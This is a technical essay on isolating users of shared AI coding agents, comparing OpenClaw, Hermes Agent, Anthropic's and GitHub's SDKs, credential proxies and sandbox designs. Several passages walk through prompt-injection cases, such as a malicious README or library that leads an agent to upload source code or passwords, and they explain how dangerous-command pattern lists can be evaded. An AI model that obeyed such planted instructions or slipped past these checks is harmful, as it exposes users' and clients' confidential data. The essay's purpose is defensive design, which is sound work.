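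Hermes Agent also compares commands with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion. By default, a second language model assesses each match. It approves low-risk commands, blocks clearly dangerous ones and refers uncertain cases to a human. Nobody is available to give approval during scheduled jobs and most automated requests, so by default Hermes Agent blocks any command in those sessions that would need it. Hermes Agent blocks a few commands, including one that wipes the whole filesystem, regardless of how the operator has configured it.

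When Hermes Agent asks a user to approve a dangerous command, the user can answer "always", which adds the command's pattern to a permanent list that applies in all future sessions. If A and B share one installation, A's answer can remove a prompt that B would have seen. Hermes Agent skips these prompts when commands run in a container, on the grounds that the commands can't harm the host. But A's commands could still harm B's files if both users' work were in the same container.

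Nous Research also tells operators never to run the gateway as root, the account with full administrator privileges. This rule is on a checklist, but the gateway doesn't enforce it at startup. The official Docker image runs the gateway under an unprivileged account.

OpenClaw refuses to run commands in one comparable situation, when the operator has configured it to run them in a sandbox but has switched the sandbox off. The two settings contradict each other, and OpenClaw can detect this without any information about its users.

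### Evidence of sharing and evidence of distrust

These products mostly base refusals on facts the software can establish, such as a capacity above one, a missing identity, a changed file or an empty list of callers. OpenClaw's multi-user check has to infer sharing from settings that often accompany it, and it only warns. Anthropic's repository guard reads the settings exactly, but a setting on its list may be harmless, and by default the guard also only warns.

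Even a perfect count of users would not measure whether they distrust each other. The colleagues' gateway has four users and the rivals' gateway has two, so a rule that treated more users as more dangerous would rank the colleagues' harmless gateway as riskier.

Agent software can instead require the operator to declare who may reach the agent. Hermes Agent rejects callers until the operator has listed or approved them. To open Discord direct messages to everyone, OpenClaw requires the operator to set the policy to `open` and also put an asterisk in the sender list, which makes it harder to do by accident. Neither rule covers whether the people who can reach the agent may see each other's work. The rivals' gateway would satisfy both rules, because its operator has listed the two rivals correctly.

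## Security policies that assume a single tenant

Agent software cannot verify that its users trust each other, but its developer can state in the product's security policy that it assumes they do. The policy sets out whom the system protects, against whom, and by what means. OpenClaw and Nous Research both publish policies that assume a single tenant. From these, security researchers can learn which flaws the developer will treat as vulnerabilities, and operators can learn which protections they must supply themselves.

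### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's rule is one trust boundary per gateway, with separate gateways for people who distrust each other, because the operator gives the agent its tools and files once, for everyone who uses it. People on a shared gateway can connect their own model accounts, but a shell command that any of them requests still runs with the agent's authority.

Stricter identity checks wouldn't change this, because B can still ask for A's files after OpenClaw confirms that the message came from B. According to OpenClaw, most failures happen when someone messages the agent and the agent does what they ask, with no exotic exploit involved. OpenClaw therefore advises operators to decide who may talk to the agent, then to limit where it can act, and to assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

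OpenClaw also treats anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration folder as a trusted operator. It treats a paired device, such as a laptop on which the gateway can run commands, as part of the same trust domain. If B pairs a personal laptop with the team's gateway, a colleague with operator access may be able to run commands on that laptop.

### Session keys and access to other people's sessions

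A session key is a label that the gateway uses to match a message to its conversation, and so to select the history the model sees. The key doesn't control who is allowed to see that history. OpenClaw grants permission earlier, when a caller presents a token, a password or a registered device, and then trusts that caller across the whole gateway. An operator can therefore request a colleague's session by its key. Longer, harder-to-guess keys wouldn't prevent this, because operators can normally list the sessions.

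By default, an agent with session tools that runs outside a sandbox can list, read, search and message every session on the gateway. OpenClaw's *Configuration* documents four settings for this access. The last column applies when A and B have separate sessions with the same agent and neither uses the agent's main session.

| Setting | Sessions that the tools can reach | Can A's session read B's? |
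| --- | --- | --- |
| `self` | The current session | No |
| `tree` | The current session and those it started | No |
| `agent` | Every session of the same agent | Yes |
| `all` (default) | Every session on the gateway | Yes |

The `agent` setting separates a payroll agent from a programming agent, but it doesn't separate two people who share the programming agent. A sandboxed session can normally reach only the sessions it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. Sandboxing one person's session therefore doesn't hide their work from someone whose session isn't sandboxed.

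OpenClaw's default is open because it treats everyone on the gateway as inside one trust boundary. If one user solved a deployment problem yesterday, another user's session can look up the answer. A narrower setting would add little protection on a gateway whose agents have an unrestricted shell, because OpenClaw keeps transcripts on disk and any process with access to the files can read them. The narrower setting is more useful where the operator has removed the shell and file tools.

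OpenClaw hasn't always used this default. In February, the GitHub Advisory Database entry *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) described the session tools' broad reach as a moderate-severity problem for shared agents whose users were not equally trusted. The fix was a setting that limited this reach and defaulted to `tree`. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2, from September, warn that agents can now read other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts, if operators have omitted the settings.

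Someone who installed OpenClaw in the spring and relied on the default could therefore lose that restriction by upgrading. The four colleagues in case 1 gain a shared record of their work. In case 2, where the developers serve competing clients, an upgrade can expose confidential transcripts even though nobody has changed a setting. OpenClaw had never supported that arrangement, so its maintainers had no commitment to keep the narrower default. An assumption about tenancy can affect later versions of a product as well as the one an operator first installed.

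### From one user to a trusting team

In May 2026, OpenClaw still described its security model as that of a personal assistant. It supported "one user/trust boundary per gateway" and recommended one user per machine. By September, it had changed the opening of its security guide to cover either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and it listed group chats and multi-user operation as supported uses.

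The earlier rules already allowed more sharing than the phrase "personal assistant" suggests. In May, OpenClaw considered it acceptable for a company team to share an agent if everyone was inside the same trust boundary and the agent handled only business. The team was supposed to run it on a dedicated machine or container, with its own accounts and no personal password managers or browser profiles. Even in March, OpenClaw had written that it was expected for one operator to see another's data on the same gateway.

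The revision therefore meant that OpenClaw now supported an arrangement it had previously only tolerated, and it built features for it. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, from July, describes session owners, a history of participants, and indicators of who is online. These help a team see who started a piece of work and who is responsible for it now. OpenClaw calls them usability features and warns against relying on owner avatars or filters for isolation.

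More people now share a gateway, but they still count as one tenant. The gateway doesn't protect users who distrust each other, and a session key only routes messages. OpenClaw's instructions for hosting several tenants follow the same rule by giving each tenant a separate gateway, called a cell.

A larger team increases the danger from outsiders, even if its members trust each other. OpenClaw notes that a shared gateway receives more varied input than a personal one, and recommends a recent, capable model because such models resist prompt injection better. If four people bring in repositories and web pages, any of them can introduce a malicious README.

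### Reports that OpenClaw closes without action

OpenClaw publishes a list of findings that it normally closes without action. The list had eight entries in May and now has ten. One addition covers reports that treat the open session default as a vulnerability in itself.

Another entry covers reports that an operator can read a colleague's session list or chat history. Researchers often classify such a finding as an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user changes an identifier in a request and receives someone else's record. For example, a bank's website has a serious flaw if a customer can change account number 17 to 18 and see a stranger's balance. When B requests the history of A's session from an OpenClaw gateway and receives it, the response is harmless if A and B are one tenant, because B was already allowed to read the history, but it breaches the confidentiality of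 A's client if they work for competing clients. The researcher and OpenClaw can therefore disagree about whether the finding is a vulnerability solely because they make different assumptions about who uses the gateway.

The tenancy assumption also applies to changes to shared files. OpenClaw closes security claims that depend on hostile tenants sharing one host or configuration. Suppose user C edits the gateway's configuration and turns off the sandbox that user D's work was using. In an ordinary multi-tenant service, C would have gained power over another customer. OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit that file as a trusted operator already, so C has used a power that the operator granted.

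Other entries have little to do with tenancy. OpenClaw closes some reports about webhook signatures because the code they describe isn't in its repository. It also closes reports that show only a prompt injection, without a bypass of a policy, login check or sandbox. It does so because it already assumes that someone can manipulate the model, so another demonstration reveals no broken control. Prompt injection can still do harm when the only user is trusted, as the malicious README shows.

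Trusting the users doesn't mean trusting the model. In May 2026, the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) published an advisory on a flaw in an OpenClaw guard meant to stop the agent from making certain lasting configuration changes. The rating stayed at high even though only the gateway's owner, whom a single-tenant policy trusts, could reach the vulnerable feature. OpenClaw treats the model as untrusted, and the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the operator.

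### Hermes Agent's policy and its real boundaries

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (April 2026) similarly describes a personal agent with one trusted operator, whom the system protects from the model's actions but "not from malicious co-tenants". A fuller July version with the same title calls the product a single-tenant personal agent and explains which of its protections an operator can rely on.

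Nous Research recognises operating-system isolation as the only security boundary against a model that is acting for an attacker. It calls the checks inside the agent's own process heuristics, meaning that they are useful but fallible. One such check is the approval prompt's list of dangerous patterns. A shell is a full programming language that can express the same deletion in endlessly many ways, so the list catches honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate attempts to evade it.

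| Protection | What it does | How Nous Research treats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval prompt | Catches common destructive commands | Heuristic |
| Output redaction | Hides text that looks like a secret | Heuristic |
| Scanner for add-on skills | Looks for injected instructions before installation | Aid to human review |
| Credential filtering | Removes keys from the environment of commands and other subprocesses | Reduces casual leaks, doesn't contain an attacker |
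| Isolated terminal | Runs shell commands and file tools in a container or on another machine | Boundary for those operations only |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Confines every process the agent runs | Boundary for all of the agent's code |

An operator can put the agent's terminal in a container and still have agent code running beside personal files. According to the policy, the agent's separate code-execution tool runs on the host, as do its plugins and the programs that connect it to outside tools. For agents that read the open web or inbound email, or that serve several people, Nous Research supports only a sandbox around the whole agent.

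A sandbox doesn't protect one caller from another if both use the same agent inside it. Hermes Agent's security policy counts any way for an unlisted caller to give the agent work as a vulnerability, but it trusts all callers on a connection's list equally. Its rival OpenClaw describes the policy the same way in an August comparison of the two products.

Session identifiers in Hermes Agent only route messages. According to the policy, knowing another caller's identifier doesn't give access to that person's output, because the software always checks authorisation again. But it checks against the list of permitted callers, so anyone on that list who knows another caller's identifier would pass. Nous Research tells operators who need to give callers different permissions to run separate agents with separate lists.

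In its user guide, Nous Research suggests stronger protection than in its policy. It says eight layers of security cover "every security boundary". These include the approval prompt, which is not a boundary under the policy, and "cross-session isolation", described as preventing sessions from accessing each other's data. The company acknowledges in the guide that its restrictions on writing files are not a hard boundary, because a shell command can get around them. In separate advice for work computers, it recommends an isolated terminal to anyone who needs containment, but omits the policy's warning about code that runs outside the terminal.

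An operator who read only the guide could reasonably conclude that A and B are safe from each other. The conflict could also affect how Nous Research handles a bug report. Under its policy, behaviour that contradicts the product's documentation is a vulnerability, so a researcher who showed one session reading another's data could cite the guide. Nous Research could reply that a security posture that permits shell access also permits access to whatever the shell can reach. Operators deciding whether to share an agent should follow the policy, because its claim is narrower and supported by reasons.

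### The objection that the policy defines the danger away

A developer who declares a vulnerability out of scope no longer has to treat it as a flaw, but one user can still read another's transcripts. The people at risk may never learn about the exclusion, because someone who joins an agent's group chat sees a chat window and has no particular reason to look for a security policy.

OpenClaw lets teammates mention each other in messages, but according to OpenClaw, a mention doesn't let the recipient open a conversation they couldn't already read. A user could easily infer that unshared conversations are private, although a colleague's agent can read them by default. With Hermes Agent, even a sole user can have an unsupported setup. Its terminal runs commands directly on the host by default, and Nous Research doesn't support combining that default with content from sources the operator doesn't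 control, such as the open web.

Nous Research excludes weaknesses in its heuristics from its security policy. It welcomes improvements to them as ordinary bug reports or code contributions, but it doesn't issue security advisories for them. If a researcher finds an easy way around the approval prompt, an operator who wrongly relies on that prompt may get no warning.

A narrow, explicit promise is safer than a claim of isolation that the software can't keep. If OpenClaw advertised private sessions while agents with shell access could still open every transcript, a consultancy might trust the claim and put competing clients on one gateway. An explicit refusal to promise isolation gives the consultancy a reason to buy a second server. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar concern about approval prompts that users click through without reading, which can create an "illusion of oversight".

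Whether the reply works depends on how many more distrusting users the advertised isolation attracts. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 installations have distrusting users despite the developer's warning, and that all 50 leak. Imperfect isolation that prevents 80% of leaks would reduce the number to 10. But advertising that isolation may attract more distrusting users, and if more than 250 installations have them, more than 50 will leak. In general, if isolation prevents a fraction e of leaks, advertising it does net harm when the number of such installations grows by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − e).

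These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. In the calculation, the extra installations come from advertising the isolation and the 80% reduction comes from building it, two decisions that the reply tends to merge. A developer can add a partial barrier, promise nothing about it, and keep most of the benefit. This is a strong argument for a modest promise, but it doesn't justify weak defaults. OpenClaw's move from `tree` to `all` needs a separate justification, which is that teams whose members trust each other benefit from shared context.

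The reply also depends on whether the person who decides to share the agent has seen the promise. That person is usually the operator, so OpenClaw's set-up notices and the multi-user warning in its audit do more good than a policy page that only researchers read. B didn't install the gateway, so B sees neither the notices nor the warning and has to rely on the operator to pass the warning on.

### Who accepts the risk and who bears it

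When one person runs an agent on a laptop, that person both accepts the risk and suffers any loss. On the four developers' server in case 2, the developers' clients would lose their confidential code, even though OpenClaw would have chosen the defaults and the operator would have chosen to share the gateway.

The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a responsibility shared among model developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, third parties that agents interact with, and users. It assigns deployers much of the practical work, such as sandboxing, restricting permissions and monitoring for unusual behaviour. In OpenClaw's case, the deployer is the operator who runs the gateway, so this division broadly supports OpenClaw's position that the operator must separate people who distrust each other.

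The forum defines suppliers of tools and harnesses, the companies that write such policies, but assigns them no particular task. It does recommend fitting security guidance to the parts of the system that each party controls, and this principle can be used to divide responsibility between OpenClaw and the operator. OpenClaw controls the default reach of its session tools and how clearly it warns about changes to them. Only the operator knows that A and B work for competitors, and only the operator can give them separate gateways. OpenClaw can reasonably leave the number of gateways to the operator, but it remains responsible for what happens when an operator leaves a setting out.

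According to the forum, the damage an agent's failure can cause grows with the trust and permissions a user grants it. This describes the laptop well. On a shared gateway, B can be careful about permissions and still lose data because the operator gave the agent a powerful token or because A opened a malicious repository. The clients have even less control, since they neither deploy nor use the agent. They also don't match the third parties the forum has in mind, which are businesses that agents interact with directly, such as merchants and website hosts.

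An operator can accept a risk to its own data, but having a written policy doesn't mean its clients have consented to risks to theirs. The operator could ask for their consent, or promise in its contracts to keep their code on separate gateways.

### From written policy to actual deployments

A policy is good evidence of what a developer intends to protect and which reports it will act on, but not of how people use the software. The February advisory on OpenClaw's session tools stated that most regular deployments run a single agent or operate in trusted environments, but it gave no figures.

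Some organisations want OpenClaw to serve many people. *Multi-User OpenClaw*, from the United Nations University (UNU), describes turning what it calls a single-user agent into a secure platform for a whole organisation without changing the agent's code. UNU reports that OpenClaw had 363,000 stars on GitHub in April 2026, which indicates interest in the software but not how many installations served several people. An organisation-wide platform complies with OpenClaw's doctrine if every group that needs protection from the others has its own gateway, but not if groups that distrust each other share one. Checking this requires examining the deployment itself.

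## Designs in which tenants share a process or container

An operator who serves several tenants from one container has to change defaults that suit a programmer working alone. Anthropic and GitHub each document how to do this with its own harness. Other designs keep credentials where the agent can't read them, or move the harness out of the container where the agent's commands run.

### Five measures for the Claude Agent SDK

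Anthropic lists five measures to stop settings and memory files in a shared container from carrying one tenant's context into another's session. Four are options that the developer's program passes when it starts a session. The operator applies the fifth, outbound network rules, at a proxy that all the container's traffic passes through.

| Measure | What it does | What stays open without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
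| `settingSources: []` | Stops the harness loading user, project and local settings, including `CLAUDE.md` files | Instructions, permissions and hooks from files that another tenant may have edited |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY=1` | Turns off the agent's automatic notes | Notes from one tenant's work, which load even with `settingSources: []` |
| A separate `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` | Gives each tenant its own global configuration file and transcript folder | One `~/.claude.json` that every session reads, and one folder with everyone's transcripts |
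| A separate `cwd` | Starts each session in the tenant's own working directory | Sessions that all start in the host program's folder and can overwrite each other's files |
| Separate outbound rules | Gives each tenant its own permitted hosts, credentials or network address | A route out through any host that another tenant needs |

The outbound rules are the easiest to leave out, because the sessions look separate without them. Suppose the operator of the four developers' server sets the other four options but keeps one list of permitted hosts for all tenants. A's client receives files on its own upload server, so that server is on the list. If someone at A's client hides instructions in a public code library that B uses, B's agent may follow them and send B's source code to the upload server, and the proxy will allow it. With a separate list for each tenant, the proxy would block the transfer.

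Automatic memory normally stores its notes in the configuration directory, so giving each tenant its own directory also separates their notes. But Anthropic lets administrators set a central policy that moves the notes to a fixed folder elsewhere, and that policy applies to Agent SDK sessions even when the developer has excluded every other settings file. Tenants with separate configuration directories would then still share one set of notes, unless the developer has also turned memory off.

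The measures also remove useful features. With `settingSources: []`, a session loses the project's written conventions and hooks, though a developer can put instructions in the system prompt and define hooks in the program. It also loses any skills (files of specialised instructions that the agent loads when it needs them), because, according to Anthropic, the SDK can only discover those on disk. The colleagues in case 1 would lose these features for little benefit.

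The SDK also handles environment variables differently in Python and TypeScript. In Python, it adds the developer's values to the environment the session inherits from the host program. In TypeScript, the developer's values replace that environment, so Anthropic's TypeScript sample copies all of it back in to keep the model key and other necessary values. If the environment contains the host program's database password, every tenant's session receives a copy. A TypeScript developer can avoid this by passing only the variables the session needs.

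### The Copilot SDK's empty mode

The Copilot SDK, a library for running GitHub's coding agent inside other programs, separates users mainly by restricting the agent's tools. Its default mode behaves like a coding agent on a laptop and can expose the host's files. For any server with several users, GitHub requires `mode: "empty"`, in which a session has no tools until the developer names them.

GitHub's samples then allow two tools, one that looks up a customer's order and one that creates a support ticket. An agent with only those tools has no general way to open another customer's files. But a coding agent needs to edit files and run commands. Once the developer allows tools that do this on the host, all users share the host's filesystem through the runtime, the process that runs their sessions. Empty mode therefore protects a support bot well, but it isn't enough for four programmers to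 share a server safely.

Other options divide what the runtime stores:

- `gitHubToken`, set for each session, makes requests to GitHub run as the user who asked. GitHub advises against sharing one token across users unless the product is deliberately built around a service account.
- `baseDirectory` gives each runtime its own folder for credentials and session data. It doesn't separate users of the same runtime, and it has no effect when the program connects to a runtime that is already running. GitHub lists that as a common pitfall, though its own Python and Go samples set the option while connecting to an existing runtime.
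- `sessionFs` sends a session's file storage to a place the developer chooses. If two tenants' sessions use the same storage area, permissions that one user has permanently approved also apply to the other. Shell commands bypass this storage layer.

The developer must also check who owns a session before resuming it, because the runtime looks sessions up by identifier. GitHub recommends recording the owner in the application's database. The sample code in GitHub's *Scaling and multi-tenancy* instead puts the user's name at the start of the identifier and compares everything before the first hyphen with the requesting user's name. This check fails if user names can contain hyphens. For example, the identifier of a session belonging to `acme-17` begins with `acme-17-`, so the code treats `acme` as the owner. A user named `acme` could then open the session, and `acme-17` could not.

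GitHub advises a separate runtime for each user when a commercial service must keep customers' data apart, when users have different credentials, or when the service must meet compliance rules. It recommends a shared runtime for internal tools with trusted users and when computing resources are scarce. It describes the isolation as "complete" with separate runtimes and only "logical" with a shared one. By this advice, the colleagues in case 1 can share a runtime, and the developers in case 2 should each have their own.

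GitHub's guide to server deployments is more permissive and presents the shared runtime as workable for commercial products too, if the developer uses empty mode, separate tokens and ownership checks. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the product has no shell or host file tools. For a coding agent the stricter advice is better, but even then "complete" may be an overstatement, because the sample for separate runtimes starts them on different ports of one machine and leaves the developer to write the function that would give each one its own account and folder.

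### How a credential proxy works

Whichever harness the operator chooses, a session usually needs credentials for the model service and the code host. A credential proxy lets the agent use a credential without being able to read it. Docker's *Manage credentials* documents such a proxy for the company's agent sandboxes, and its main steps are typical:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a request. Where the key would normally go, it has only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.
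2. The request reaches a proxy on the host, outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the destination with a list of known services.
3. If it finds a match, the proxy looks up the real key and writes it into the request's authentication header, replacing whatever the agent put there.
4. The proxy forwards the request. The destination accepts the key and answers, and the proxy passes the answer back to the agent.

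Encryption complicates the third step, because a proxy can't add a header to a request that it can't read. Anthropic describes three ways around this. Claude Code can send its model requests unencrypted to the proxy, which encrypts them before forwarding them. For other services, the proxy can decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but the container must trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can call a tool that runs outside the container and makes the authenticated request.

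The proxy prevents theft of the key. If an injected instruction makes the agent print its environment and send the result to an attacker, the attacker gets a useless placeholder. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026), published by the hosting company Vercel, notes that the agent's code can still misuse a key while it is running. Suppose D's agent may use GitHub, and a README tells it to publish D's source code there as a public snippet. The destination is on the list, so the proxy adds D's valid key, GitHub accepts the upload, and the attacker reads the code on a public page. Docker's built-in entry for GitHub covers the snippet service as well as the main site.

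An operator can reduce misuse by having the proxy inspect what the agent is trying to do. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a git proxy checks details such as whether the agent is pushing to the permitted branch before it attaches the real token, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a stricter design for Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents as automated jobs. The agent can read from GitHub but can only queue its changes. After it exits, other software discards any type of change the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces a limit such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. These checks would stop the public snippet if the workflow's author had allowed only pull requests. They would be less likely to stop confidential code inside an ordinary pull request, because pull requests normally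 contain code.

With several tenants, the proxy must also identify which tenant sent each request. If it chooses a key by destination alone, C can use it as a confused deputy to open D's repository. Docker's stored service keys are available to all of a user's sandboxes by default, which is convenient for one person with several projects. An operator serving competing clients would have to assign each key to a particular sandbox.

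Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a proxy for external tools in Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents. The proxy receives a token linked to the session and uses it to fetch that session's credentials from a vault. This design would give weaker protection inside one shared container. If C's and D's processes run under the same system account, a command that C requests may be able to read D's session token, and the proxy would then treat C as D. The proxy can therefore tell tenants apart only if something else keeps them from reading each other's tokens.

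### The harness inside or outside the sandbox

The Agent SDK normally runs inside the same container as the code it works on. This is simple, because the harness, the project and the agent's notes are all on one disk, and an operator can use existing software without changing it. The operator can instead run the harness on its own servers. The harness then sends each command the model generates to a sandbox, which runs it and returns the output.

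OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but warns that this puts the harness's work and the model's commands within the same boundary. When OpenAI released new sandbox features in April, it advised developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft, and to keep credentials out of the environment where the model's code runs.

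Anthropic first ran the harness for Managed Agents inside the container, then moved it out. Anthropic writes that in the original design, a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, which contained tokens. An attacker could have used those tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower powers, but this would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with them, and the guess would have become less safe as the model improved.

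The move also made the service faster, because a session no longer waits for a container it may not need. The median delay before the model's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile delay fell by more than 90%. None of the design documents from Anthropic, GitHub, OpenAI, Docker or Vercel reports how often one tenant's data reached another, or how many attacks a design withstood. The documents are good evidence of where a credential is supposed to be and which limits the designers already know about, but finding out whether the separation holds requires attacking a running system and counting the failures.

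Some designs sandbox only part of the harness's work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while the file tools, hooks and external tool servers run directly on the host. If A and B share that host, the sandbox might stop B's shell command from opening A's code, but B's file tool could still open it unless a permission rule prevents this.

Running the harness outside the sandbox makes it easier for several users to share memory deliberately. Luzzardi, whose company Mendral runs one agent for dozens of engineers in the same organisation, describes the method in *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*. The model reads and writes files with ordinary commands. The harness checks each path and sends project files to the sandbox, but keeps memories and skills in a database that the whole organisation shares. If the agent learns how one engineer's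 team releases its software, it can later use that when working for a colleague. With the harness inside the sandbox, Mendral would have had to reconcile copies of the same notes from many sandboxes.

This suits case 1 well. In case 2, the operator would have to divide the database by client, and a mistake in one query could show A's notes to B. Luzzardi also acknowledges that shell commands bypass the harness's path check. Mendral's instructions and command filter discourage the agent from looking for the notes that way, but neither fully prevents it. The bypass is fairly harmless here because shell commands reach only the sandbox's disk, and the notes aren't stored there.

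Moving the harness out of the sandbox protects the harness's keys, but the sandbox still contains the client's source code, and the agent's commands may need their own keys to download packages or push changes. Ubl and Arora therefore recommend combining a separate harness with a credential proxy for the sandbox. A harness that holds every tenant's keys is also a more valuable target for attackers. Anthropic's vault reduces this danger because the harness in Managed Agents never receives the credentials for external tools.

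### The four developers after every measure

Suppose the operator in case 2 does everything the Agent SDK's hosting guide recommends for a shared container. A to D each have their own working directory, configuration directory and list of permitted hosts. Automatic memory is off, no settings load from disk, and a proxy holds the credentials. All four sessions still run in one container under one system account.

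B can now ask the agent to list the folder above its working directory and print a file from A's project. The `cwd` option sets where B's session starts but doesn't restrict which files it can open. Both folders belong to the shared account, so the operating system returns the file.

Anthropic tells developers to choose directories that no other tenant can read, but the options in its sample name the directories without restricting access to them. In a separate warning about the SDK's defaults, Anthropic gives the stronger instruction to run each tenant in its own filesystem. If an operator copies the sample without following either instruction, the harness won't mix tenants' context by accident, but a tenant can still deliberately read another's.

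| What the four tenants still share | Attack or failure that remains |
| --- | --- |
| System account | B's agent opens A's code, transcripts and configuration by path |
| Kernel | Code that exploits a flaw in the kernel escapes the container and reaches everyone's data |
| The operator's own program | A faulty lookup gives B's session A's folder, or resumes A's conversation for B |
| Credential proxy | A matching error adds A's key to B's request |
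| Central policy settings | One bad or malicious change affects all four sessions |
| Memory and processor time | One tenant's session starves the others |

The operator can close the account gap within the shared container by giving each tenant a separate system account with private folders. Another option is Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which uses the operating system to restrict each process to the folders and hosts on its list. Either one would block B's request for A's file and protect the session tokens that the proxy relies on, but the tenants would still share a kernel. GitHub says the security design of its Agentic Workflows similarly trusts the kernel, along with the container software and three privileged containers, and does not cover attacks that infer data from side effects such as timing.

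Separate accounts don't correct mistakes in the operator's program, which identifies B before any session starts. To resume a conversation, the program looks up a session identifier in its database and passes it to the SDK. If the query finds the latest session by project name alone, and both A and B have a project called `website`, B may receive A's conversation. If the program also selects A's account and folder, every later check will succeed, because A's account is allowed to open A's session.

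When tenants share memory, one can also interrupt another's work. Anthropic calculates how many sessions a machine can hold by subtracting overhead from its memory and dividing the rest by the most one session may need. A machine with 10 GiB of memory, 2 GiB of overhead and a ceiling of 2 GiB per session can hold four sessions. If A's session grows to 6 GiB, the operating system may end B's session to free memory. Sessions have no overall time limit by default, so the operator needs to cap each tenant's memory as well as the container's total.

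Moving the harness out of the sandbox would make the model key safer. But if all four developers' commands still ran in one sandbox under one account, B's command could read A's code. To prevent that, the harness would have to send each client's commands to a different sandbox.

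## Designs that give each tenant its own instance

An operator can run a complete copy of the harness for each tenant instead of changing one harness to separate its users. The four developers with competing clients would then have four installations, each with its own process, files and credentials. If B asked for A's folder, the agent wouldn't find it, because B's copy has no access to A's files. Each copy can still treat all its users as one tenant, which is correct as long as every user is assigned to the right copy.

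In OpenClaw, the operator separates tenants by creating a copy for each one by name. Anthropic's self-hosted runners sort sessions automatically by the account or agent that started them.

### What an OpenClaw cell contains

OpenClaw's trust model allows one trust boundary per gateway, so an operator with several tenants gives each tenant a cell, which is a complete gateway in its own container. To create a cell, the operator runs a command such as `openclaw fleet create acme`. According to OpenClaw's *Fleet*, the command generates a random access token for the new gateway, prints it once, and starts a container with its own network and its own folders on the host. The operator then adds the tenant's model credentials and chat accounts inside that cell.

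No OpenClaw component relays messages for more than one cell. If A's client writes to its agent on Telegram, the message goes to an account that only that client's cell uses. OpenClaw has put off building a shared chat account that would sort incoming messages by tenant, because it would need explicit rules for identity and authorisation. Keeping accounts separate avoids one of the failures still possible in the shared container, where a faulty lookup in the operator's program could give A's folder to B's session.

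By default, each cell can use up to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes. Disk space has no default limit. The operator can set one, but it covers only the container's writable layer, not the host folder where the cell keeps its persistent state. A tenant that fills that folder could leave the others without space unless the operator also sets a quota on the host.

By default, cells can send data anywhere on the internet. If a README in A's project tells the agent to upload every password it can find, the upload may well succeed, but the cell holds only the passwords of A's client. On the shared server, the same README exposed all four clients' passwords.

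The `fleet doctor` command checks each cell's hardening, limits, network and folder permissions, but not who holds its token. If an operator gives acme's token to both A and B, they share acme's cell as they would a shared server, even though its container is well protected.

### The isolation ladder

Every tenant has to trust the host and whoever administers it. An administrator can read a cell's token from the container's settings, open the tenant's files, replace the software or enter the running container. OpenClaw explicitly does not aim to protect tenants from a compromised host. The consultancy's clients may accept this, since they have already given the consultancy their code. But if A also administers the server, A can read the other three clients' code even if it is in separate containers.

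OpenClaw describes three arrangements, from weakest to strongest:

1. Hardened containers on one host, which Fleet creates by default, suit tenants who trust the operator and the host.
2. Containers with stronger isolation, or small virtual machines, suit higher-risk work. The operator has to set these up, because Fleet only chooses between the Docker and Podman commands.
3. Separate virtual or physical machines with separate administration suit tenants who are hostile or who don't trust the same operator.

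Stronger containers make it harder for B's code to break out, but one person can still read every tenant's data unless the instances are administered separately. None of these arrangements makes it safe for two tenants to share a gateway.

Fleet normally runs every cell under the user ID of the operator who created it, even though OpenClaw advises against putting people who distrust each other under one operating-system account. The containers keep the cells apart, but if code escaped from A's cell, the private permissions on B's folder probably wouldn't stop it, because the same user ID owns both folders. Competing clients therefore have a reason to want stronger isolation even if they all trust the operator.

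### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Programs use system calls to ask the kernel to open files and network connections. In an ordinary container, these calls go straight to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code in one container reach the others. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, which leaves an attacker fewer places to look for such a flaw.

gVisor puts another program in between. It handles most system calls itself, so malicious code has to exploit gVisor first and then has only limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine has a kernel of its own. An attacker who breaks that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among virtual ones. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, leaves out unnecessary emulated hardware to give attackers less to exploit.

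Anthropic compares the costs for operators of its agents:

| Technology | What tenants on one host still share | Documented overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary container | Host kernel, hardware, administrator | Low |
| gVisor | Host kernel, though with much less direct access; hardware; administrator | Almost none for pure computation; simple system calls take about twice as long; heavy opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
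| Firecracker virtual machine | Hypervisor, hardware, administrator | Starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |

The slowdown in opening and closing files matters for coding agents because installing packages and building software can open thousands of small files. Suppose a test run takes 60 seconds and spends 3 of them opening and closing files. If gVisor makes that part 10 times slower, the run takes 57 + 30 = 87 seconds. At 200 times slower, it takes 57 + 600 = 657 seconds, or about 11 minutes. An operator should therefore time a real build before choosing gVisor.

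Firecracker's 5 MiB memory overhead is about 0.1% of the 4 GiB that Anthropic suggests for one Claude Code session. But Anthropic rates the performance overhead of virtual machines in general as high, and warns that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because much depends on the hypervisor and the code that emulates devices.

### How a runner locks to one owner

An operator of OpenClaw cells has to name each tenant in advance. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a fleet of interchangeable runners, each of which takes on an owner when work arrives:

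1. A developer starts a session and chooses an environment, which is a named group of runners. Anthropic's servers put the session in that environment's queue.
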